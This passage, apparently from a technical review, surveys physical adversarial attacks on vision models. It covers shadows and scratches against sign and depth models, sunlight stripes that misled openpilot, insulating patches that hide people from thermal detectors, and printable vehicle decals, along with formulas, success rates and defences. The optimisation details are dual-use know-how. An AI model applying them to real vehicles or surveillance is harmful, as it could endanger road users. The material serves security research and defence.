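Li and colleagues did not test a defence against their stickers. Zhong and colleagues retrained both sign classifiers with a random shadow on each training image. At average shadow strength, the share of attacks that failed rose from 1.7% to 40.9% on LISA-CNN and from 9.5% to 25.6% on GTSRB-CNN. Successful attacks needed four to nine times as many queries, and accuracy on clean signs fell by only about 0.1 points. Most attacks still worked, perhaps because random shadows are easier to classify correctly than the optimised ones used in the attacks. They did not train on optimised shadows because running the search for every image would take too long.

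Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022) presented a stronger defence in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*. They added shadows to the training images and gave the classifier a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue. This channel contained either a map of the image's edges or a black and white version made by comparing each pixel with its immediate surroundings. A shadow darkens a pixel and most of its neighbours together, so the outlines of letters and symbols largely remain.

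| Share of attacks that failed on German signs | k = 0.20 | k = 0.43 | k = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.6% | 9.5% | 33.3% |
| Training on random shadows | 15.9% | 28.4% | 55.3% |
| With local black and white map | 73.8% | 76.6% | 78.6% |
| With edge map | 75.4% | 78.0% | 85.5% |

Accuracy on clean signs fell by about one percentage point. The attack still succeeded on more than a fifth of signs at average strength, and Wang and colleagues say this is not good enough for road signs. They tested only simulated shadows.

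### Scratches and stripes of sunlight

Later work has made lens attacks less conspicuous and extended them beyond classification. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) replaces printed dots with two straight scratches on a lens cover. Each scratch spreads bright light, such as a headlight's, into a streak across the image. The attack is meant to make a model misjudge how far away a vehicle is. The attacker chooses an angle and an offset for each scratch, four numbers in all, and the camera's optics determine the length of the streak.

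In tests on image files, the strongest attacks made vehicles seem 32% closer or 36% further away on average, while random scratches changed the same two models' estimates at night by 3% and 6%. In the main night-time test, one scratch had nearly 80% of the effect of two. The physical test compared a camera with a scratched cover to a second camera with a clean one as a car approached. At about 20 metres, the largest error was close to 30%, or 6 metres. With the car's lights off at night, the average change was at most 1.6%, whereas a printed dot is visible in every frame.

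He and colleagues also compared search methods. Particle swarm search needed 440 evaluations for each attack. CMA-ES, which draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards the best ones, did slightly worse with 100 evaluations and about as well with 200. With so few variables, particle swarm search may use more evaluations than necessary. Training the model on scratched images did not help much, because new scratches optimised against the retrained model still caused errors of up to 34% at night.

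Shadow attacks have moved from signs to roads. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024, revised 2026) describes an attack that lets sunlight through slits in a canopy, casting bright stripes inside a shadow instead of the usual dark shape on a lit surface. Lane detectors mistake these stripes for painted markings, and software that removes dark shadows before lane detection tends to leave them in place. Four numbers describe a stripe: its width, length, angle and distance from the real marking.

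In simulation, two parallel stripes could form a false lane, but one stripe was not enough to misdirect a car. In a field test on a mock road, a car running the driver-assistance software openpilot followed two stripes into cardboard barriers. People who watched simulated drives in clear weather missed the stripes in 80% of trials. They also raised no alarm in 86% of trials without stripes, so the attack made them only slightly more suspicious. The videos showed a car moving at about 10 km/h with no traffic.

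Projectors can cast detailed images, so their patterns do not have the same built-in smoothness, and they have transferred poorly across models and viewpoints. *CAPAA* (2025) reports that patterns designed for one classifier often fail on others, and optimises over several classifiers at once. *VIPA* (2026) makes the camera's position part of the attack's definition. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) still uses a simpler pattern against vision-language models, localised light described by a few values for shape and colour.

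The defence tests on the sunlight stripes give the most direct evidence that coarse patterns withstand blurring. Median blur and added noise removed almost none of the false lane markings, and even extreme JPEG compression removed only 39 to 45%. Tracking lanes over successive frames worked better, preventing 59 to 68% of the errors.

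## Infrared patches whose shape is all that is optimised

A thermal camera records heat from surfaces, so it works in complete darkness but does not register printed colours. Each pixel has a single grey value that depends on the surface's temperature and how readily it radiates heat. To hide a person from a detector that uses thermal images, researchers attach insulating material to clothing. The material holds back body heat and appears as a dark area.

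Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, used aerogel, a light insulating material, and found that its grey value was almost the same all over. An attacker can therefore optimise only the patch's outline and its position on the body, not a pattern inside it. Several pieces can together form a pattern, but Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, argue that spreading heat and the low resolution of thermal cameras (theirs had 384 by 288 pixels) rule out fine detail.

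The effectiveness of an infrared attack depends on how the insulation is arranged as well as how much of the body it covers. In *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested shirts made with aerogel. A shirt with an optimised pattern of blocks lowered a detector's average precision by 64.6%, compared with 28.3% for a random pattern and 22.8% for a shirt insulated all over. In a later design, described in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fixed identical aerogel squares inside the clothing and optimised only each square's two position coordinates and its angle. The attack succeeded 80.11% of the time indoors, compared with 26.53% for randomly placed squares.

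A single piece with a free outline is quicker to make than such clothing, but the attacker must describe the outline with numbers that software can optimise. Researchers have done this with grids, splines, rays and Fourier series.

### A grid whose cells gather together

Wei, Yu and Huang divided the person's image into pixels and gave each a value between 0 (uncovered) and 1 (covered). With these values in a mask M, the attacked image is

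x′ = x · (1 − M) + cold grey value · M

This formula lets gradients from the detector reach every cell, but without added penalties the optimiser covers scattered cells all over the body. The group therefore minimised the detector's highest confidence score plus two penalties. One keeps the covered area small and pushes values towards 0 or 1. The other encourages the covered cells to cluster.

The gathering score of a cell depends on its eight neighbours. It is high when they are covered and the neighbours next to them are covered too. These values follow from the published formula:

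| Position of a covered cell | Gathering score |
|---|---|
| Inside a solid area | 0.43 |
| On a straight edge | 0.21 |
| At the corner of a square | 0.11 |
| In a line one cell wide | 0 |
| On a checkerboard, or alone | 0 |

Cells on an edge score half as much as cells in the interior, so the term favours short outlines, much as total variation does. For 64 covered cells, the scores total 21.0 in one 8 by 8 square, 15.4 in four separate 4 by 4 squares and 0 in isolated cells. Splitting the square into four loses only about a quarter of the reward, so the optimisation may still produce several pieces if they fool the detector better.

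The group measured the cost of each penalty on image files, using the detector YOLOv3:

| Terms in the objective | Success rate | Appearance of the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 100% | Fine pattern like a QR code |
| With the penalty on size and on values between 0 and 1 | 99.6% | Separate grains |
| With the gathering term as well | 93.6% | Compact patch |

Gathering the cells reduced the attack's effectiveness by six percentage points. The paper reports a gathering score of 0.47 for the finished masks, above the formula's maximum of 0.43, so the software must scale the score differently.

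Position mattered about as much as shape. Ordinary shapes such as squares and triangles succeeded in 54% of cases at the optimised position, and optimised shapes in 60% at random positions. With neither optimised, the success rate was zero. In a physical test at 4 metres, the detector missed the person in 94.67% of video frames at a confidence threshold of 0.5. The patch took about half an hour to make, compared with about ten hours for the patterned clothing.

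### Points joined by a smooth curve

The gathering term does not smooth the patch's edge, which makes the patch harder to cut out, according to *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023). *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead describes the edge directly, using points placed around a circle and joined by a spline, a smooth curve that passes through every point. Moving the points changes the shape. Each point must stay in its own sector of the circle, outside a small inner circle and within the person's body. These rules stop the outline from crossing itself, becoming too narrow or extending beyond the body.

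Aerogel is white in ordinary light, so the group looked for shapes that would fool both a visible-light detector and an infrared one. They assumed that the attacker sees only the detectors' scores, and searched with differential evolution. In its usual form, this method combines three existing candidates, a, b and c, as a + F · (b − c), where F is a fixed number, and mixes the result with a fourth candidate. The new shape replaces the fourth candidate if it does better. With 30 candidates and 200 rounds, the search tests up to 6,000 new shapes. A shape's score depends on whichever detector it fools less well, so the search cannot succeed by fooling only one.

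Using two patches per person, the attack fooled both YOLOv3 detectors in 73.33% of images, compared with 5.23% for circles, squares and other ordinary shapes of the same size in the same places. The optimised shapes tolerated some manufacturing and placement errors. Shifting the patches by 3 pixels reduced success to 64%, shifting them by 5 pixels reduced it to 55%, and removing a tenth of the patch reduced it to 61%. In tests with real cameras at 4 metres, with a threshold of 0.7, the patches fooled both detectors in 73.5% of frames from the front and 46.5% from 30 degrees to the side.

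Hu and colleagues used a 6 by 6 grid of blocks with curved edges. Each block is either present or absent, and a limit on the curves keeps neighbouring blocks from colliding. They optimised one pattern for all the people in a dataset, using the same particle swarm search as the shadow attack on road signs. They made the pattern from cold patches worn under a raincoat, and it succeeded in 92.59% of photographs at a threshold of 0.5.

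### Rays from a centre

Both searches treat the detector as a black box. Gradients would make the search more efficient, but they need a mask that changes gradually when the outline moves. Chen, Li and colleagues had made such a mask in *Shape Matters* (2022), for attacks on image classifiers in visible light. They drew rays from a centre at equal angles and joined the ends to form a polygon, so that the attacker could optimise the length of each ray.

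To decide whether a pixel lies inside, software draws a line from the centre through the pixel to the polygon's edge. If the pixel is at a fraction x of the distance to the edge, its mask value is

½ · [1 − tanh(100 · (x − 1))]

This value is almost exactly 1 well inside the edge, 0.5 on it and almost 0 outside. Because it changes smoothly, the gradient shows whether lengthening a ray would help the attack.

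In the basic version, each ray meets the outline only once, so the patch cannot have a hook or a deep fold. Chen and colleagues also built a version in which a ray can cross the outline several times, although Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, describe the single crossing as a strict limit of the method.

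One of their visible-light experiments tested shape alone by making every patch plain white. The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs that each classifier misclassified. The circles and squares covered about 3% of the image, and the optimised shapes about 2.5%.

| Classifier | Square | Circle | Optimised shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v2 | 4.4% | 6.8% | 25.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.6% | 2.2% | 20.7% |
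| ResNet-152 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 23.6% |

As a further control, the group filled in the dents in each optimised outline. On ResNet-152, this more than doubled the covered area, to 5.7% of the image, but reduced the attack's success rate from 23.6% to 5.0%. The details of the outline therefore contributed more than the area it covered.

### A boundary made of rotating arrows

Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, introduced a description that keeps the smooth edges of splines and also supplies gradients. Several of the same researchers then applied it to thermal images in the 2026 paper. The boundary of the patch is

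F(t) = Σ cₖ · e^(ikt), for k from −K to K

where t runs from 0 to 2π. F(t) is a complex number, f(t) + i·g(t), which gives a point's horizontal position f and vertical position g.

Each term is an arrow of fixed length that rotates as t increases. The arrow for k = 1 turns once anticlockwise, the one for k = −1 turns once clockwise, and the one for k = 3 turns three times anticlockwise. The complex coefficient cₖ sets the arrow's length and starting direction. Placing the arrows end to end gives a point on the boundary, and this point traces the whole outline as they rotate. The arrow for k = 0 does not turn, so c₀ only sets the position of the shape.

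If c₁ = 1 and the other coefficients are zero, the boundary is a circle of radius 1. Adding c₋₁ = 0.5 turns it into an ellipse:

| Angle t | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First arrow, e^(it) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Second arrow, 0.5·e^(−it) | (0.5, 0) | (0, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| Point on the boundary | (1.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (−1.5, 0) | (0, −0.5) |

The arrows point the same way along the horizontal axis and in opposite directions along the vertical axis, so the half-axes are 1.5 and 0.5, and F(t) = 1.5·cos t + 0.5·i·sin t.

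Terms with larger k add detail. If the attacker instead adds c₋₂ = 0.2 to the circle, the outline gets three bulges, and its distance from the centre varies between 0.8 and 1.2. With a large enough K, the terms can approximate any closed outline, including one with hooks and folds.

At K = 6, the default for thermal images, there are 13 complex coefficients, or 26 real numbers. Yong and colleagues' published sample code draws the shape on a 200 by 200 pixel grid, so optimising each pixel would mean setting 40,000 values.

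### Turning the curve into a mask

The detector needs an image, so software has to work out which pixels lie inside the curve. It uses the winding number, which counts how many times the curve goes round a given point. For a pixel at (x, y), this is

W = (1/2π) ∫ [(f − x)·g′ − (g − y)·f′] / [(f − x)² + (g − y)²] dt

where f′ and g′ are the rates at which f and g change with t. Suppose an observer stands at the pixel and keeps facing a point that moves along the boundary. The fraction in the formula is the speed at which the observer turns. An observer inside a simple curve makes one full turn, so W is 1 (or −1 if the curve runs clockwise). One standing outside turns one way and then back again, so W is 0.

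For the circle of radius 1, the fraction at the centre is always 1, so its average is also 1. At the point (2, 0), outside the circle, the fraction is −1 when the moving point is nearest and ⅓ when it is furthest away. The moving point spends more of its journey on the far side, and the total is zero.

The curve may cross itself during optimisation, which can produce winding numbers such as 2 or −1, so the software takes the absolute value of W and caps it at 1. A figure of eight is a single closed curve, but its two halves meet only at a point and would separate when cut out. Yong and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that any set of coefficients gives a single closed outline and so guarantees a shape that someone can make.

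### How the gradient reaches the coefficients

An exact winding number would be of little use for optimisation. It jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary and is constant everywhere else, so a small change to the curve would leave almost every pixel unchanged. The software, however, replaces the integral with a sum over N points on the curve, which softens the jump. For a circle, along a line from the centre that passes midway between two of these points, the sum gives

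W = 1 / (1 + ρ^N)

where ρ is the distance from the centre divided by the radius. The table compares this with the mask formula for rays.

| ρ | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winding sum, 100 points | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Ray formula | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Both methods surround the shape with a narrow soft edge, and the pixels in that edge provide the useful gradient. With 1,000 points, as in the sample code, the soft edge of a circle 160 pixels across is only about half a pixel wide, but it still contains a few hundred pixels that provide gradient for the 26 numbers being optimised.

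Each optimisation step combines two gradients. The first measures how the detector's score would change if a pixel near the edge became colder, and the second measures how that pixel would change if a coefficient changed slightly. Their product, summed over all pixels, determines how to adjust the coefficient. For example, if more cold material beside the left shoulder would lower the score, the update pushes the boundary outwards there. Every coefficient affects the whole outline, so the update also moves the boundary slightly elsewhere.

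### Penalties on area and on detail

Yong and colleagues minimise

attack loss + area + 0.1 · detail penalty

The attack loss is the sum of −log(1 − s) over every box that the detector proposes for the person, where s is the box's confidence score. A box with a score of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum, while one with a score of 0.1 adds 0.1. Minimising this sum pushes all the scores down together, whereas the grid attack lowers only the highest score at each step.

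The area term is the average value of the mask. It makes the patch shrink wherever covering the person does not help enough.

The detail penalty applies to the coefficients with k of 2 or more in either direction:

Σ max(0, |cₖ| − γ · (|c₁| + |c₋₁|))

γ is a fixed fraction, and Wang and colleagues suggest 0.25. In the ellipse example, |c₁| + |c₋₁| is 1.5, so each of the other coefficients can reach 0.375 without a penalty, and one of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.125.

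Wang and colleagues also required the basic ellipse to be larger than all the finer terms combined, typically by a factor of two. The thermal version omits this requirement. At K = 6 there are ten finer terms, and if each reached 0.375 they would add up to 3.75, two and a half times the total for the ellipse. The penalty also treats k = 2 and k = 6 alike, although k = 6 makes a much more wrinkled edge at the same size. K limits detail more firmly, because no weight in the objective can produce a term with k above 6.

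During optimisation, the software also shifts the patch by up to 10 pixels, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, and varies its size and grey level. This is the usual averaging over random views (EOT).

### Success depends on the confidence threshold

Yong and colleagues compared their method with the earlier ones on about 120 thermal images of pedestrians. They chose the people YOLOv3 detected with the highest confidence and fitted a separate shape to each person.

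The success rate depends on the confidence threshold. An attack that leaves a score of 0.65 counts as a success at a threshold of 0.7 and as a failure at 0.6. Operators can lower the threshold to miss fewer people, but this causes more false alarms.

The spline attack succeeded on about 95% of people at a threshold of 0.8 but on only 10% at 0.6, so about 85% of people still had scores between 0.6 and 0.8 after the attack. The grid attack was also very sensitive to the threshold. The Fourier shapes did better than all three earlier methods at every threshold. They covered an average of 11.67% of the box around the person, or about two A4 sheets for a box 175 by 60 centimetres.

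Some of the difference may come from when each search stops. The published spline algorithm ends as soon as the score is below the chosen threshold, and Yong and colleagues say they kept most of its published settings. Their own search on YOLOv3 runs until the score has stayed below 0.1 for ten steps, up to a maximum of 1,000 steps. A search that stops at its first success will leave many scores just under the threshold. The spline attack was also designed to fool two kinds of camera at once, which is harder.

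A different comparison also found that the earlier methods did poorly outside their original tests. In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried them on the detector YOLOv5, where the gathered grid succeeded in 23.66% of cases and the spline in 21.32%. Their own design, which reached 81.18%, is a coarse pattern of 8 by 6 cells, each either cold or at normal body temperature, and the cold cells don't have to be connected. In a separate test of resolution, 8 by 6 cells succeeded in 74.91% of cases. Increasing the grid to 11 by 9 cells lowered the success rate by about 18 percentage points, which the group attributes to a harder search.

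### How much detail the outline needs

Yong and colleagues varied K while keeping the other settings the same. The table shows the average fall in YOLOv3's confidence score.

| K | Real numbers | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 18 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 26 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 34 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 42 | 0.78 |

The gains level off near K = 6, and outlines with more terms are harder to cut. The size of the patch matters at least as much. Shrinking the square that contains the shape from 0.6 to 0.2 times the size of the person's box reduced the loss of confidence from 0.72 to 0.20.

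In the earlier visible-light work, Wang and colleagues compared a white Fourier shape with a plain rectangle, ellipse, triangle and star of similar area. In their published example, the detector's confidence stayed between 93.2% and 94.9% with the plain shapes and fell to 15.9% with the optimised one. However, *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024) reports 100% success on thermal image files with an ellipse, which needs only K = 1. Its attack searches for the best ellipse, whereas Wang and colleagues did not optimise their plain shapes, so position and proportions may explain part of the difference. Without the same threshold and area in both tests, it is hard to say how much a complicated outline adds.

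A detailed outline seems to matter more when the attack targets a chosen label. Wang and colleagues also optimised shapes on an empty black background to make classifiers name a particular object. Confidence in "ice bear" rose from 1.14% at K = 5 to 98.86% at K = 25, and above K = 20 most of the classifiers named the intended object in over 96% of cases. Unlike a photograph with a patch on it, these images contained no real object that could influence the classification.

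### Average precision on four detectors

Success rates at one threshold are a poor measure of how well the detector still separates people from the background. Average precision (AP), which accounts for every threshold, gave very different results. It was 1.0 for all these images before the attack.

| Detector | AP after the attack |
|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.91 |
| YOLOv8 | Modest fall |
| RetinaNet | 0.30 |
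| Faster R-CNN | 0.21 |

AP depends on the order of the detection scores. If an attack lowers a person's score from 0.9 to 0.08 but every false detection scores below 0.08, the person still ranks first and the AP does not change. On YOLOv3, the Fourier shapes mostly lowered the scores without changing their order, so an operator could in principle find most of the people again by lowering the threshold far enough. On RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, the shapes also disrupted the order.

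The original paper on the grid attack reported that AP on YOLOv3 fell to 12%. Yong and colleagues suggest that earlier studies got such low values by ignoring detections that scored below a cut-off such as 0.5. In their own test, which counted detections regardless of score, no method lowered AP on YOLOv3 by more than 9 points.

*Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (2023) trained a detector to recognise random patches as well as people, and the detector's AP stayed at 0.91 under the grid attack. But the undefended YOLOv3 had the same AP after the Fourier attack, so AP alone does not show that a detector would still report people at its usual threshold.

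Smoothing the image offers little protection against a uniform patch, reducing the grid attack's success only from 93.6% to 85.6%. Retraining worked better, provided the training shapes were similar to those in the attack. Yong and colleagues found that training YOLOv3 on rectangles, stars and other simple shapes did not protect it from Fourier shapes, but training on Fourier shapes made it more resistant.

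### A person walking towards the camera

For the physical test, the group cut one optimised shape from insulation made of fibreglass and aluminium foil. A person carried it towards the camera, from 45 metres away to 15 metres.

| Distance | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 to 45 m | 10% | 92% | 100% |
| 25 to 35 m | 11% | 60% | 88% |
| 15 to 25 m | 4% | 16% | 31% |

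At a threshold of 0.5, the attack worked reliably from far away but failed in most cases nearby. At 0.1, it rarely worked at any distance. The physical patch therefore has much of the same sensitivity to the threshold that Yong and colleagues criticise in earlier work. In another test, at night with the person standing still 20 metres away, the attack succeeded 100% of the time at a threshold of 0.7, 96% at 0.5 and 23% at 0.3.

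The group suggests that the detector has more detail to use when the person is close. Distance may also help the attack simply because small figures get lower scores. *AdvSerial*, a visible-light attack tested from 5 to 30 metres, gives this explanation for why YOLO detectors become easier to fool further away. In the Fourier tests, a second person without a patch stood or walked nearby, and the detector found that person with high confidence between 20 and 40 metres. But the paper doesn't give the second person's miss rates for each distance range, so the effect of distance alone is unknown.

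Other infrared attacks became weaker with distance. At a threshold of 0.5, the curved blocks fell from 100% at 4.8–6 metres to 85% at 8.4 metres, and the grid patch fell from 94.67% at 4 metres to 77.25% at 6 metres. Hu and colleagues blame the loss of thermal detail as the person becomes smaller in the image. These results do not directly contradict the walking test, which covered 15 to 45 metres and used different cameras and patches. Yong and colleagues showed that one shape, optimised on a single image, could work on several people and from the back as well as the front.

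### The gap between shapes and free pixels

Yong and colleagues describe earlier shape-only infrared attacks as "significantly weaker" than visible-light patches with optimised pixels. Their digital results clearly improve on those earlier attacks, but the paper does not show that the gap has closed. It does not test a visible-light patch with optimised pixels for comparison, and its physical results are weak at low thresholds.

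Chen and colleagues' ray experiments with classifiers are the closest thing to a controlled comparison of shape and pixels. On ResNet-152, a white patch with an optimised outline fooled the classifier on 23.6% of images. When the attacker could also choose the pixels inside it, success rose to 97.9% at nearly the same area. A plain circle with pixels the attacker chose reached 97.8%, so optimising the outline as well added almost nothing at this size. It helped more when the patch covered only about 0.5% of the image, raising success from 44.8% to 52.2% with a slightly smaller area.

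The difference was smaller when the patches were printed. The group photographed everyday objects with a patch beside them. The classifier was wrong in 16% of pictures without a patch, 30% with a white patch and 60% with a patterned one, so the white patch added only 14 percentage points.

Physical results for detectors are harder to compare. The printed patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, far closer than any test of the Fourier shape. *AdvSerial* is a better match. In good light, it kept the scores of YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 mostly below 0.5 as a person walked between 5 and 30 metres from the camera, whereas the Fourier shape succeeded in only 31% of cases between 15 and 25 metres. The attacks used different cameras and images, but this comparison also favours visible-light patterns at the shorter distances.

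Infrared attacks can be much stronger when the attacker is not limited to one outline. A static version of the coarse *AdvDyn* pattern, made of foil and insulating tape, succeeded in 94.45% of indoor tests between 2 and 8 metres, even at a threshold of 0.3. Its success rate fell to 52.78% outdoors against an urban background. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports that patterns spread over the clothing achieved 98.8% success against YOLOv11 in visible light and 99.4% in thermal images. The weakness of a single cut-out may therefore come more from the restriction to one connected piece than from thermal imaging itself.

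Yong and colleagues optimised a white Fourier shape for the visible images in their matching visible and thermal pairs. They call it equally effective, but they show only examples and did not compare it with a free-pixel patch of the same area, which their images would have allowed.

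## Printed roof decals and the cost of each physical constraint

Most attackers impose several physical constraints at once, so their results do not show how much each one weakens the attack. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) starts with a decal whose pixels can all be changed freely and adds the constraints step by step. The decal is a flat print for the top of a vehicle, meant to stop a drone's vision software from recognising the vehicle.

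The group trained and tested the decals mainly in a simulated city, using seven vehicles for training and three others (a box truck and two pickups) for testing. The 2,534 test images show the three test vehicles from heights of 19 to 63 metres and at angles from directly overhead to 70 degrees off the vertical. The main target was SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. The group scored each prediction by its overlap with the vehicle's true outline, calculated as the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. An attack succeeds if this overlap is at least 50% without the decal and below 50% with it.

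### The five levels

| Level | Constraint added |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: every pixel of the decal is free |
| 1 | No detail finer than the camera could record |
| 2 | Total variation penalty that spares the edges of a reference design |
| 3 | Only colours from a fixed palette |
| 4 | Colours close to those of the reference design |

The reference design is a cargo marking that has no adversarial effect of its own. At level 2, the smoothness penalty at each point of the decal is

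(colour change in the decal) · exp(−(colour change in the design) / 0.1)

The penalty applies in full where the design's colour is uniform. It falls to 37% of its full value where the colour changes by 0.1, on a scale of 0 to 1, and to below 1% where the colour changes by 0.5. Under ordinary total variation, the penalty for a shape of uniform colour is its contrast times its perimeter. In this version, a shape that follows a sharp outline in the design adds almost no penalty, while any other shape adds the full amount. The optimisation therefore strongly favours recolouring the design's existing areas over adding new ones.

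Level 4 lets each colour move a fixed visible distance from the design without penalty. It also adds the design's own colours to the palette, so it is not strictly a narrower version of level 3.

The search uses penalties, and software also converts the decal at every step into one that meets the constraints. With the eyeglass frames, by contrast, the optimiser could keep any fine detail that improved the attack objective by more than the penalty it added.

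### Detail that the camera cannot record

Shrestha and colleagues call the pixels of the decal's own design texels, to distinguish them from the pixels of the camera image. The number of texels that fall within one image pixel, measured along one side, is

ρ = R · g / s

where R is the number of texels across the decal, s its width in metres, and g the width of ground that one image pixel covers. With 256 texels across 2.0 metres and 0.056 metres of ground per pixel, ρ is 7.17. The whole decal is then about 36 pixels wide in the image, so some 65,500 texels shrink to fewer than 1,300 pixels.

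Stripes one texel (0.8 centimetres) wide would average to a uniform colour in the camera image. The camera needs at least one pixel per stripe to record light and dark stripes separately, so each stripe must be about 5.6 centimetres wide. At level 1, software blurs the decal by an amount that depends on ρ, which removes most of the finer pattern before the attack is scored.

In the simulation, 0.056 metres per pixel corresponds to a camera about 40 metres directly overhead. At that height, the limit should weaken the attack only slightly, because the camera would lose the detail anyway. At 20 metres, ρ is only 3.6, and the limit removes detail that the camera could have recorded.

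The next table shows how well a finished level-4 decal worked at different heights, in images taken from nearly overhead. The middle columns are calculated from the simulated camera's focal length.

| Height | Width of the decal in the image | Texels per pixel | Success on SegFormer-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 47–75 pixels | 3.4–5.4 | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 36–47 pixels | 5.4–7.2 | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 28–36 pixels | 7.2–9.0 | 6.7% |
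| 50–63 m | 23–28 pixels | 9.0–11.3 | 3.6% |

Shrestha and colleagues consider this decline consistent with the detail formula. However, the decline is steepest below 40 metres, where the camera should still record most of the detail that the limit allows, so some other effect of the vehicle's smaller image probably matters more there. Each row is based on only 55 to 68 images of three vehicles.

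### Free pixels against all the constraints

In the one properly matched comparison, the group trained two decals, each 1.2 metres wide, for 3,000 steps on the same 855 images. The level-0 decal succeeded in 4.2% of cases and the level-4 decal in 0.1%. The optimiser could set 196,608 values in the level-0 decal and 378 in the level-4 decal. The 378 values would correspond to three colour values for each of 126 areas, so the level-4 decal is close to a region-level perturbation whose shapes come from the design.

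The attack rarely succeeded even when the pixels could vary freely, probably because the decal was small. At the distance used in the formula, it would be about 21 pixels wide in the image. The model had located the vehicle in 1,800 clean images, so the two success rates correspond to roughly 76 and 2 successes.

Other comparisons used decals 2.0 metres wide:

| Test | Training steps, free / constrained | Free pixels | All constraints |
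|---|---|---|---|
| Views from nearly overhead | 3,000 / 6,000 | 55.5% | 22.3% |
| All views | 3,000 / 3,000 | 26.5% | 12.7% |
| A fifth of the images | 1,000 / 1,000 | 17.1% | 14.7% |

The decals in each pair differ in more than their constraints. In the first pair, the constrained decal had twice as much training and was divided into areas differently, which left it 1,386 values to set. Too little training can't explain its lower rate, but because of these differences, the gap doesn't show how much the constraints alone lowered it. In the other two pairs, the group trained only the constrained decal with simulated printing effects, such as changes in ink, gloss and lighting.

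The last two rows suggest that short training makes the constraints' effect look small. The gap was 2.4 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 13.8 after 3,000. A decal with nearly 200,000 free values may take longer to train. This reading is tentative because the two rows use different sets of images and a single run for each decal.

Shrestha and colleagues also tried to compare all five levels. With 400 training steps, success peaked at level 2, which combines the detail limit and total variation. They attribute the peak to insufficient training of the less constrained decals and do not present the five-point curve as a finding. Woo and Lee also found that some smoothing made a patch much stronger in image files, possibly because it made the search easier.

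Only the results for levels 0 and 4 come from adequate and equal training. The loss between them reflects the combined effect of the detail limit, the smoothing, the palette and the reference design, so how much of it comes from smoothing alone is unknown. Measuring that would require equally trained decals at levels 1 and 2.

A poor search can also make a constraint appear to reduce an attack's success more than it does. When the group attacked another segmentation model, UPerNet-Swin-T, with all the constraints, the first decal succeeded in 0.5% of cases, barely more than the unoptimised design (0.3%). After the group changed the loss and the way the software chose a palette colour for each area, success rose to 5.9%. The same changes made no clear difference on SegFormer-B0.

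### Colours the printer can reproduce

To find out which colours they could print, the group printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and measured the results. The printed colours typically differed from the requested ones by 14.4 on a standard colour-difference scale, which is easy to see. They were also 46% less vivid on average.

The eyeglass group printed and photographed its own palette, and Wei and colleagues also describe the printable colours as "acquired from the physical world". Shrestha and colleagues are therefore not quite right to say that earlier attackers calculated the non-printability score from a fixed reference palette. The newer step is to make the measured colours a firm limit during training and to test what difference they make.

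For that test, the group trained pairs of level-4 decals with 17 identical settings. One decal in each pair used colours spaced evenly through the digital range, and the other used the measured colours. They repeated the training with three random starting points. The table lists the models for which the two palettes' results did not overlap, except Faster R-CNN, a detector for which the separation was negligible. CLIPSeg segments whatever a text prompt describes, and YOLOv8n and FCOS are detectors.

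| Model | Evenly spaced colours | Measured colours | Unoptimised design |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 65.5% | 77.5% | 17.3% |
| SegFormer-B0 | 10.6% | 14.7% | 0.1% |
| SegFormer-B2 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 55.3% | 43.4% | 32.6% |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 53.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% |
| YOLOv8n | 6.2% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| FCOS | 6.6% | 5.6% | 4.9% |

The measured colours made the attack stronger on three of the six ordinary segmentation models and weaker on CLIPSeg and two of the four detectors. The high rates for DeepLabv3 cover only the 27% of images in which it had initially found the vehicle, and the gain on SegFormer-B2 is half a percentage point.

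Surprisingly, the restriction helped. The group first suggested that a duller palette acts as a kind of smoothing. This is plausible because lower contrast also means lower total variation. A decal with less contrast between its areas might depend less on patterns that the camera averages away.

To test this, the group trained more decals against SegFormer-B0 and the detector RetinaNet, changing only the palette. Some palettes were more or less vivid than the measured one, and some had more or fewer colours. Three others had random hues but the same lightness as the measured palette and roughly the same vividness. The table shows some of the results for SegFormer-B0.

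| Palette | Number of colours | Average vividness | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
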